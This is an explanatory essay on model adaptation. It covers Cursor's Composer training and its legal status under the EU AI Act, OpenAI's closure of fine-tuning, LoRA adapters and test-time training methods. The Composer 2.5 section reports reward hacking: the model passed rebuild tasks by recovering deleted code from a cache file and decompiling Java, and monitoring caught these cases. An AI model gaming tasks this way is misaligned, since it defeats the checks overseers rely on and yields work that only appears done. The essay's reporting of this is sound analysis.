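When a long task exceeds the amount of text Composer 2 can handle at once, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training favours summaries that led to successful work over those that left out something the model later needed.

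Cursor also kept a KL penalty, which the Olmo 3 team had removed. An exact calculation would require a sum over every possible response, so the training program estimates the divergence from the tokens the model happens to write. Let r be a token's probability under the model that training should stay close to, divided by its probability under the model in training. Two common estimates are

estimate 1 = −log r

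estimate 2 = (r − 1) − log r

Both estimates are right on average, because r averages 1 over everything the model might write. Many programs use the second, which varies less while the two models are similar. But suppose the model in training writes a token it gave a probability of 0.1%, and the other model gives that token 50%. Then r is 500, the first estimate is −6.2 and the second is 493. A few such tokens could dominate an update, so Cursor used the first estimate.

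### Average and best-of-K success

On tasks kept out of training, Cursor tracked the average success rate and best-of-K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. Both rose together throughout the run, unlike in some studies of mathematics and programming. The team concludes that training did more than make the model favor solutions it could already produce, and Rush writes that the model seems to be learning new ones.

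Cursor's curves show only that this run did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve, which agrees with the results for other agents that use tools over many steps. Best-of-K success can rise just because training makes solutions the model could already find more likely, unless K is so large that the starting model has run out of new solutions to find. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If training raises the rate to 10%, that chance becomes 57%.

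### Side effects and the rewards against them

While monitoring training for unintended habits, Cursor's team found that the model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. At another point, it stopped using most of its tools and did everything through the command line. Code can pass its tests despite either habit, so a reward for correctness alone would not have discouraged them. Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for specific faults, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

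The team could penalise only the habits it noticed, and it noticed these because they annoy developers. A habit that left no trace in the finished code or the conversation would have been harder to catch.

Developers also dislike waiting, so Cursor subtracted a penalty for effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens the model wrote and read, its tool calls and its turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the formula becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). The first three units of effort then add 2 points to the penalty, but after 99 units the next three add only about 0.3. The formula therefore penalizes an unnecessary search heavily on a simple request but very little in the middle of a long repair. Composer 2 learned to save effort by, for example, making several tool calls at once.

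The penalty gave Cursor another reason to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the Olmo 3 team also left out. When every attempt in a group succeeds, their rewards may differ only because of small differences in effort or style. Dividing by the standard deviation could then make a gap of a hundredth of a point count as much as the gap between success and failure.

### Scores and prices

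The table compares Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. Kimi K2.5 has two sets of scores, one from Cursor's harness and one that Moonshot published.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repairs) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

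On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi did in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Much of the improvement on that test may therefore come from familiarity with the harness. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more robust, since Composer 2 beat even the higher Kimi score by 10.9 points.

The largest gain came on Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' working sessions. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the typical request is much shorter and vaguer. Cursor argues that these tasks are closer to real work, which seems right. But outsiders can't rerun the test, and Composer 2 had an advantage because it was trained in the harness that the test uses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still scored higher, at 63.9. All the published scores are for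 programming, so they don't show how much of Kimi's other abilities Composer 2 lost, or whether it still refuses the requests that Kimi refused.

There is better outside evidence for the next version, Composer 2.5, from May 2026. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third on an index of coding agents, with 63 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 65, each in its maker's harness and at a high effort setting. On average, a task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at maximum effort.

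Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2.5. The fast mode, which is the default, costs six times as much for the same answers. The low price is possible partly because the model uses only 32 billion parameters for each token. Like NVIDIA, Cursor used distillation to train a small add-on that speeds up generation by drafting tokens ahead.

### Composer 2.5 and the 85% figure

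Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the changes in training, one of which gives the model feedback on a single step within a rollout. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, recovers and finishes the task, that one bad call among hundreds barely affects the reward. Cursor now inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the bad call and recomputes the model's probabilities, which lowers the probability of the wrong tool. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the reminder towards those with it. This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher.

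Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program. The model in training has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result. Composer 2.5 found workarounds for some of these tasks. In one case it recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor detected these cases with automated monitoring. A workaround that the monitors missed would have earned the full reward, and training would have made it more common.

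According to a chart caption on Cursor's product page, *Composer*, Composer training and reinforcement learning made up 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5. The other 15% went into Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, the two generations of Moonshot's model, so Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did (0.85 / 0.15). By comparison, all post-training for Olmo 3 Think used about a tenth as much compute as training its base model, and for InstructGPT the figure was less than 2%.

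The caption gives a share without amounts or a unit, and the unit could matter a lot. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, but generation took most of the chips' time in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The share could therefore be much larger in chip-hours than in operations. It is also unclear whether the 85% includes failed experiments, the making of synthetic tasks, or the earlier run that produced Composer 2. Nobody outside Cursor has checked the number, and the company has a commercial reason to stress how much of the model is its own work.

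Even a much lower figure would show that later layers are not always cheap. To compete with the best general models in one field, Cursor had to pay for training on the scale of a base model. It also has fewer queries than Moonshot to spread that cost over, because it offers Composer 2.5 only through its own product.

### From Kimi to Grok

When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it also said that it was training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the total compute. It is working with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has one of the world's largest collections of AI chips. The 85% figure helps explain the decision to start from scratch. If Moonshot's models supplied 15% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, they would supply only 1.5% of a run ten times as large. Starting from Kimi again would have saved little compute and tied Cursor to Moonshot's design.

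Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) cites online accounts of a June conference where Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, gave more details. He reportedly said the new model had more than 1.5 trillion parameters, was trained on over 100,000 chips and no longer depended on Kimi. SpaceX had just exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares.

The plan appears to have led to Grok 4.5, which the two companies trained together and SpaceXAI launched on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers and agents work together. The model costs $2 per million input tokens, 4 times the standard price of Composer 2.5, and $6 per million output tokens, 2.4 times the standard price.

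The developers of Grok 4.5 also departed from Cursor's earlier case for specialisation by choosing broader data, including science and office work. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano had argued that a model's weights have a finite capacity, which is better used entirely for software engineering. The two models differ too much in size for their results to show which approach is better.

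According to the announcement, an old copy of Cursor's own code accidentally entered the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor had presented that benchmark as free of such leaks because its tasks were private, but private tasks can still leak when a company trains models on its own working data.

Development has since moved further from Kimi. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes another joint model, which has a new, larger base than Grok 4.6 and had a longer run of reinforcement learning. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November but kept its harness. The Composer page now carries the new name and still offers Composer 2.5, so a model built on Kimi K2.5 remains on sale alongside its successors.

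### Naming the base model

Cursor did not name Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2, and others made the connection public. Moonshot replied on 20 March 2026 with a post congratulating Cursor and saying it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor then named the base model in its technical report, which explained the choice, and in its announcement of Composer 2.5.

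Moonshot's reply answered the question of permission, but customers had a separate reason to know which model Composer 2 was built on. Suppose researchers find that Kimi K2.5 writes insecure code in certain situations. Heavy retraining may have removed this fault from Composer 2, but a bank that uses the model would want to test for it, and would know to do so only if it knew that the two models were related.

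### Who answers for a modified model

European law has a partial answer. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that modifies someone else's model could fit that description after even a tiny change, so the Commission added a test based on compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

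The test for Composer 2.5 is whether Cursor's share exceeds 25%, because a third of the original is a quarter of the combined total. At 85% it does, and it still would if the true figure were half as large. Cursor should therefore count as a provider if it offers the model in the EU. The companies behind most adapted models would not count as providers. For example, the post-training of Olmo 3 Think and of InstructGPT would fall well below the threshold if a separate company had done it.

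The one-third rule is only an indication. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If a modifier can't know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use fixed thresholds instead. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes.

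A company that modifies a model has duties only for the modification. Cursor would have to document its changes and its new training data, and Moonshot would be responsible for the original. Providers of models under a genuinely free licence may be exempt from giving technical documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. If Moonshot qualifies, Cursor would have to document its own training, which accounts for 85% of the compute, but neither company would have to provide full technical documentation for the rest. Moonshot would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

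Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, including safety evaluations and incident reports. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities that create such risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations. Composer 2.5 may well be above that threshold. If Cursor's 85% refers to operations, the total passes 10^25 as soon as Moonshot's 15% exceeds 1.5 × 10^24. At six operations per active parameter per token, Moonshot would reach that figure after training on about 7.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used nearly twice as many for V3-Base. Moonshot's model could therefore be below the threshold while Cursor's modified version is above it. Whether Cursor then has the heavier duties depends on whether the Commission adds the two companies' compute together, as the word "cumulative" suggests. A provider that passes the threshold has to report its compute in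 operations, to two significant figures.

Documentation is also written as if the model will stay the same for a while. Cursor has trained Composer on the reactions of real users and released improved checkpoints several times a day. A description of the training method could stay accurate through these updates, but a safety test of one checkpoint would be weaker evidence about a checkpoint released days later.

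Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, although it is easy to measure, which is a good reason to use it in a rule. InstructGPT behaved very differently from GPT-3 after very little extra training. A company that made a similar change to an open model today would use far less compute than the one-third threshold, so it would not normally become the model's provider.

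## OpenAI's fine-tuning service: models tuned for single customers

Few companies can retrain a model on the scale of Composer. From 2023, OpenAI offered them a much smaller layer of training, in which it tuned one of its own models on examples the customer uploaded. OpenAI kept the weights and charged for each use of the tuned model.

The service opened for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). In the same announcement, OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. OpenAI is now closing the service, and most customers' tuned models will have stopped working by mid-January 2027.

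### What customers bought

The basic product was small-scale SFT. In its guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI set a minimum of 10 examples and recommended starting with 50 good ones. If 50 made no difference, it advised customers to rethink the task before adding more. A sample job in the guide trained on 1,700 tokens and took about 15 minutes. If the earlier findings about small sets of examples apply here, tuning this light mostly changes the form of a model's answers. Customers could also use the service for distillation by collecting good answers from GPT-4.1 and tuning the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini on them.

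One benefit of tuning was a shorter prompt. Without tuning, a company has to send its instructions and examples with every query and pay for those tokens each time. Tuning moves some of that material into the weights. The job site Indeed tuned GPT-3.5 to explain its recommendations to job seekers and shortened its prompts by 80%. Its volume then grew from under a million messages a month to roughly 20 million.

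OpenAI's staff also helped larger customers directly. They spent a few weeks working with SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, to tune GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. Satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5.

### The Harvey model

The most ambitious of these projects was a model of American case law for Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey had already tried prompting, document retrieval and ordinary tuning. OpenAI's *Harvey* describes how the two companies then added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal data, starting with Delaware cases and expanding to the whole country. OpenAI changed every step of training from midtraining onwards and used feedback from lawyers, which made the result more like Composer than like a model tuned on 50 examples.

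OpenAI reported that the model gave 83% more factual responses than GPT-4 and that lawyers preferred its answers 97% of the time. The 97% figure comes from Harvey, which showed lawyers at 10 of the largest law firms both models' answers to the same question. The companies did not publish the number of lawyers or questions, or say whether the lawyers knew which model wrote each answer.

The 83% figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not define a factual response or explain how they were counted. It could mean that the share of correct answers rose, for example from 30% to 55%, or that longer answers contained more correct statements. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said that lawyers usually preferred the new model because its answers were longer and more complete. Asking GPT-4 for more detail might have reduced that preference. Harvey found that retrieval worked only for simple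 questions, but it published no scores for GPT-4 when given the same cases to search.

Weinberg also said that the model did not invent cases and that every sentence was supported by the case it cited. That would matter more for legal research than the preference score, but Harvey gave no error rate, and both companies were selling the product they had tested. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that lawyers preferred a model trained on a large body of case law over GPT-4.

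### How LoRA adapters work

Changing all of a model's weights for each customer takes a lot of memory, and the provider must store a complete copy of the model for each customer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids both problems. OpenAI's guide does not name the method behind its basic service, but the company's staff-assisted projects used methods of the same general kind as LoRA.

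Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. At each step, the model multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W to get a new list. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices, A and B:

output = Wx + s × B(Ax)

Here s is a fixed number that sets the strength of the correction. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the developer chooses a rank of 16. Then A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and turns the 4,096 numbers in x into 16. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and turns those 16 back into 4,096. The number of weights to train is

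all of W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

A and B: (16 × 4,096) + (4,096 × 16) = 131,072

which is 0.8% as many. B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapted model begins exactly equal to the original, and gradient steps then change only A and B. The two together, for every matrix the developer chooses to adapt, make up a LoRA adapter.

This saving limits how the correction can change W. At rank 16, the correction depends on only 16 combinations of the 4,096 inputs. Rank 16 is often enough to teach a tone or a format, but a body of new knowledge the size of American case law would probably need a much higher rank, or training of the full weights.

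### Many adapters on one running model

Adapters also make tuned models cheaper to serve. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Full copies for 100 customers would take up 1,400 gigabytes and require 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An adapter with 0.8% as many weights as the model would take up about 0.11 gigabytes, so the base model and 100 adapters would need about 25 gigabytes and fit on one chip.

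Customers can share the chip's time as well as its memory. To generate a token, the chip has to read the base model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The serving program therefore batches queries from several customers, reads W once, computes Wx for each query, and adds that customer's own correction B(Ax). The corrections add only about 0.8% to the arithmetic for those matrices, although handling many small ones separately adds some delay. A company that sends ten queries an hour can then pay for a small part of a busy chip. With its own full copy of the model, it would have to pay for a chip that was idle most of the time, or wait for the weights to load.

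However, an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, because A and B correct one particular W. A newer model has different weights and often matrices of a different size, so a customer who wants to move to it has to tune again from its saved examples. As other customers leave for newer models, the shared base also becomes more expensive per query, because the cost of running it is spread over fewer queries. The provider then has good reason to retire it, regardless of what the remaining customers spent on their adapters.

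### The closure

OpenAI closed the service in stages. Most of the dates below come from the August 2026 and November versions of *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never tuned a model could no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train new ones |
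| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 15 December 2026 (originally 6 January 2027) | No new training jobs for anyone using the self-serve platform |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their tuned versions |

The November version gave 6 January as the last cutoff. OpenAI has since moved it forward by three weeks, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), which quotes the new notice.

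Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base model. OpenAI's timeline confused some customers by saying that tuned models work until the base is "deprecated". Elsewhere, OpenAI uses that word for a model that still runs but whose retirement it has announced. GPT-4o, for example, has been deprecated since 14 October, but its tuned versions run until January.

That announcement gave customers three months' notice. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. It adds that these customers have no OpenAI base model left on which to tune a replacement. A model tuned just before the December cutoff would be usable for about a month. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay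 for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but does not say whether this covers tuned models.

In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI said it was closing the service because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and it was seeing fewer uses that needed tuning. As recently as 2025, OpenAI had compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a tuned one to a tailored suit.

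Customers objected on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted when OpenAI retired the base model. The same customer noted that few models could be tuned anyway, only GPT-4.1 models with SFT and o4-mini with reinforcement learning. Another complained that prices for new models had risen sharply in 2026, and a third guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that prompts and retrieval could not give the characters a consistent personality.

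A few forum posts can't show how common such needs are. OpenAI can see how many customers use the service, but it has published no figures on the decline in use that it gave as a reason for closing it. The limited choice of models to tune may have caused some of that decline.

### When a tuned model pays for itself

Suppose a company answers customers' emails with AI. It can send a general model a long prompt full of instructions and examples, or fine-tune a model and send a prompt that is 80% shorter. The 80% figure is invented.

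| | General model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per query | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Price per million input tokens | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Output tokens per query | 200 | 200 |
| Price per million output tokens | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Cost per query | $0.0058 | $0.0027 |

The tuned model saves $0.0031 per query, even though each token costs more. Training costs $400, and staff time to write and check the examples and test the result costs $12,000. The company breaks even after

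$12,400 / $0.0031 = 4 million queries

or 10 months at 400,000 queries a month. Over two years it would come out $17,360 ahead. But if the provider retires the base after six months, the company will have saved only $7,440 and lost $4,960. It can reuse its examples on another base, if there is one to tune, but it has to pay for the training and testing again.

The company can also lose its savings while the tuned model still works. If a general model at half the price comes out after six months, using the long prompt with it costs $0.0029 per query and the saving falls to $0.0002. Recovering the remaining $4,960 would take another five years. Discounts for repeated text can also remove the saving, because many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. If 4,000 of the 5,000 input tokens are identical each time and cost a tenth of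 the usual price, the general model costs $0.0022 per query and is cheaper than the tuned one from the start.

Actual prices have moved both ways. OpenAI is retiring four models in January and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Luna costs less per token than any of the four, according to Digital Matters, but by default it reasons before answering, which can use enough extra tokens to raise the total bill. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January.

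### The case for general models

A tuned model competes with the best general model on the market, which other companies keep improving at their own expense. When a better general model comes out, a company that relies on prompts can switch as soon as it has tested it, while a company with a tuned model has to tune again or fall behind. In 2024, Harvey's other founder, Gabe Pereyra, similarly advised other founders to build for where models were going, so that a new release would not solve their problem "as a side effect".

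General models can now also do much of what small fine-tunes taught, such as keeping to a format or tone, when instructed to. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, accepts that tuning works but considers it too expensive, risky and slow compared with good prompts, tools and quality control around a leading model. Sawers's article appeared on the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for the approach Abdullin prefers.

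Tuning can also go wrong without the customer noticing, including by making the model less safe. A company can delete a bad instruction in a minute.

### Drexler's case for specialists

The researcher Eric Drexler argued for the opposite outcome in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). He expects many specialised models to do most of the work, while large general models specialise in choosing which of them to use and combining the results.

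His economic argument starts from the cost of training, which is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens. Developers get the best results by increasing the two together, so a model with ten times the parameters costs about a hundred times as much to train. The computing for one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion each, or 10,000 of 5 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have 10 to 100 times as many parameters for storing knowledge, and each would handle 10 to 100 times as many queries per dollar.

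Drexler thinks this suits the structure of knowledge, which he describes as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised fields. A single model that covers every field is large and expensive, and it includes fields that a given query does not need. Specialist models can also work in parallel, and their owners can update one without retraining the rest.

Drexler concedes that computing is only part of the cost. Someone has to choose the field, select the data and judge the results, and the people qualified to do this are employed in hospitals, universities and engineering firms, seldom in AI companies. Developers have mostly built larger general models because capital has been easier to find than these experts' time. Drexler expected this barrier to fall because fine-tuning services would let such experts adapt models with guidance from AI assistants, without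 knowing machine learning. In the invented example, staff time made up 97% of the cost of fine-tuning, so cheaper help with data and testing would encourage specialisation far more than cheaper training would.

Drexler's calculation is too favourable because it assumes there is enough separate text to train each specialist. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a 5-billion-parameter model needs about 100 billion, ten times the legal data that OpenAI added for Harvey. Most specialists would have to fill the gap with general text, and 10,000 models would each use much of their capacity to learn the same grammar and common facts. Drexler notes that fine-tuning an existing model avoids some of the costs. Adapters on a shared base avoid more, because the general knowledge is stored only once, but they give up most of the extra capacity and the lower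 cost per query that he calculated.

### What other providers still offer

Sawers reported in May 2026 that companies could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. If better general models had made tuning pointless, other providers should be giving it up too. OpenAI's decision also did not affect the use of LoRA on open models. Digital Matters' December checklist covers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and lists only OpenAI's tuning service as closing, but it is selective and omits Amazon.

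These services are evidence against the claim that nobody needs tuning, but only weak evidence for Drexler's forecast. A cloud company may keep a little-used service because a few large customers want it. Drexler expected fine-tuning services to bring in domain experts, but less than a year after his forecast, OpenAI closed its service to new customers, citing a falling need for fine-tuning.

Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes software for monitoring AI systems, suggests that the market has split. A few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as Cursor, train more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a general model. This fits the break-even calculation, since only a company that handles a great many queries or gains a lot from better answers can recover the cost of extensive training before the next general model arrives. It also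 fits what DeepSeek and Xiaomi do, which is to distill their specialist models into one general model.

For companies that do tune, who controls the base model matters as much as the tuning method. A company that tunes an open model can keep the weights and run them for as long as it likes, so nobody can cut short the time it has to recover the cost of tuning. But if a hosting company drops that base model because too few other customers use it, the company has to pay for its own chips and no longer saves money by sharing them.

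## Adapting a model to a single query

Developers finish all the layers described so far before the user asks anything. A finished model can still be adapted to a single query by changing the prompt, letting the model reason for longer, or changing some of its weights while it answers. These methods are listed roughly from least to most compute, though a light change to the weights can take less compute than a very long chain of reasoning.

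### Changing the prompt

The cheapest adaptation leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software instead adds text to the user's question, such as a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), worked examples, or documents that a search program retrieved. OpenAI used a system prompt instruction to keep a model from bringing up goblins.

The added text affects the answer through attention. In each layer, the model multiplies the numbers that represent a token by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. (This "query" is not the user's question.) It then weights every earlier token by how well that token's key matches the current query:

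score of token j = (query · key_j) / √d

attention to token j = exp(score_j) / sum over all tokens of exp(score)

Here d is the length of the lists. The result is an average of the tokens' values, weighted by attention.

A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point. If thousands of prompts begin with the same instructions, the provider can compute the keys and values for that opening once and reuse them. This is called prompt caching, and it lets providers charge less for repeated text. Changing a word near the start changes the keys and values of every token after it, so companies put the fixed text first and the user's question last. Caching saves computation but uses memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values of 32,768 tokens take up about 4 gigabytes.

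Adding text to a prompt helps less as the prompt grows. Suppose one token in a document matters, and its attention score is 5 points higher than each of the others. Among 1,000 other tokens it gets 13% of the attention, but among 100,000 it gets 0.15%. To get half the attention, it would need a lead of 6.9 points in the first case and 11.5 in the second. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this effect score dilution. When they hid one bug in code or one error in a bank log, the accuracy of Qwen3 models fell sharply as the surrounding text grew.

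### Reasoning for longer

The second method has the model write more before it answers. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much. If output tokens cost $5 per million, for example, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning adds five cents to a query. A program can also sample many answers and choose the most common one, which multiplies the cost by the number of samples.

Longer reasoning helps when a problem needs more steps, but it may not help a model find something it has overlooked. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, extra reasoning improved accuracy on short inputs but made almost no difference on the longest. They argue that the model uses the same weights to search the document while it reasons, so it misses the same information again. Their proof covers a single attention layer, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better.

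### Training on similar text

The third method, changing the weights, is called test-time training. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes each input as its own learning problem, in which the model has to do well only on that input. The input comes without an answer, so the model has to train on something else.

One way to adapt a model to a single query is to search a large collection for passages similar to the query and take a gradient step on each. The closest passages are often near-copies of one another, which wastes steps. *Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching* (Khamis and Maalouf, 2026) addresses this with a method called HullFT. It represents texts as points, with similar texts close together, and looks for a few passages whose weighted average lies near the query. HullFT skips near-copies of passages it has already chosen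 because they barely move the average closer to the query. Passages with large weights appear several times in the training set, and HullFT saves time by reusing their gradients.

Khamis and Maalouf tested HullFT on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 12 kinds of text. With 1.75 seconds per query for search and training, it reduced prediction error to 74.5% of the original level, compared with 78.4% when using the nearest passages alone. Its advantage disappeared when the methods had more than about 4.5 seconds. The error fell to 43% on computer code but only to 87% on posts from the Hacker News forum. Code contains much repeated text, so part of the benefit may come from finding near-copies of the test passage. Current models are far larger than GPT-2, so each gradient step would take much more computing.

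### QueST: training on problems made from the query

A model can also write its own training material. *LADDER* (2025) had a model generate variants of a hard integration problem, practise on them with reinforcement learning, answer the original, and then return to its old weights. QueST, from May 2026, replaces the reinforcement learning with a brief round of SFT. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, describe three steps:

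1. The model writes five problems that resemble the user's, with solutions.
2. The program trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter on them, usually for 10 gradient steps, or 40 for competition problems from AIME.
3. The adapted model answers the original question, and the program resets the weights.

The researchers compared QueST with two other ways of training on a query. TENT makes the model more certain of its predictions, and TLM makes it better at predicting the text of the query. These are average scores on seven mathematics tests:

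| Model | Unadapted | TENT | TLM | QueST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.0 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 23.9 | 26.3 | 31.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 21.7 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 28.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 28.1 | 27.3 | 28.8 | 34.1 |

QueST improved every model, by 6.4 points on average, but most of the gain may not come from changing the weights. On one test of 500 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 53.4 unadapted and 68.6 with QueST. It scored 66.6 when given the generated problems, presumably in the prompt, but no adapter. Training the adapter therefore added only 2 points, or 10 problems.

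The starting scores are also unusually low. Qwen3-8B did worse than the smaller Qwen3-4B and much worse than its own base version, which suggests that the test conditions did not suit it. On GPQA, a four-choice science test, QueST raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 22%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing, to 47%. Some of that gain may come from formatting answers so the grading program could read them. Song and colleagues also switched off the Qwen3 models' long reasoning. QueST beat taking the most common of up to 64 short answers and used fewer tokens, but a comparison with a model with long reasoning on would be more useful.

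Song and colleagues give no running time. If each generated solution is as long as the final answer, the model writes at least six times as much text as it would otherwise, and the user also waits for the training. Using eight problems instead of five raised the score from 68.6 to 70.4 but increased the added work by 60%.

QueST doesn't check the generated solutions, and even correct ones may teach the model the wrong thing. One question asked how many different values a sum could take if brackets were added. All five generated problems copied its wording and had the right answer, 4, but the adapted model still answered 2. In another case, the adapted model identified a cosine it had calculated as impossible, then repeated the calculation several times. Its training examples contained only successful solutions, with no examples of finding and fixing a mistake.

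### Updating how a model searches a document

When a query involves a long document, the model can be trained on that document, but this takes a lot of computing. Ordinary training changes the matrices that produce keys and values, so the program has to reread the whole document after every step. Bansal and colleagues calculate that one such step takes about as much computing as generating 1.2 times as many tokens as the document contains, or 120,000 tokens for a 100,000-token document.

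Query-only test-time training (qTTT) reads the document once and stores the keys and values. It then takes gradient steps on short passages from the document, changing only the matrices that produce queries. This changes how the model searches the stored keys and values, which remain valid. With the same computing budget, qTTT worked better than longer reasoning. It raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2, a test of questions about long documents, and by 14.1 points on parts of another test, ZeroScrolls.

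Later tests of qTTT gave mixed results. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *EASE-TTT* that it raised the average scores of three small models on six question-answering tasks by 2.9 to 5.6 points. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) found in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* that three models gained less than a point on RULER, a synthetic test of finding information in long text, and a fourth lost 4.7 points. Both teams were comparing qTTT with their own methods, and the models and settings differed, so the original gains may depend on careful tuning.

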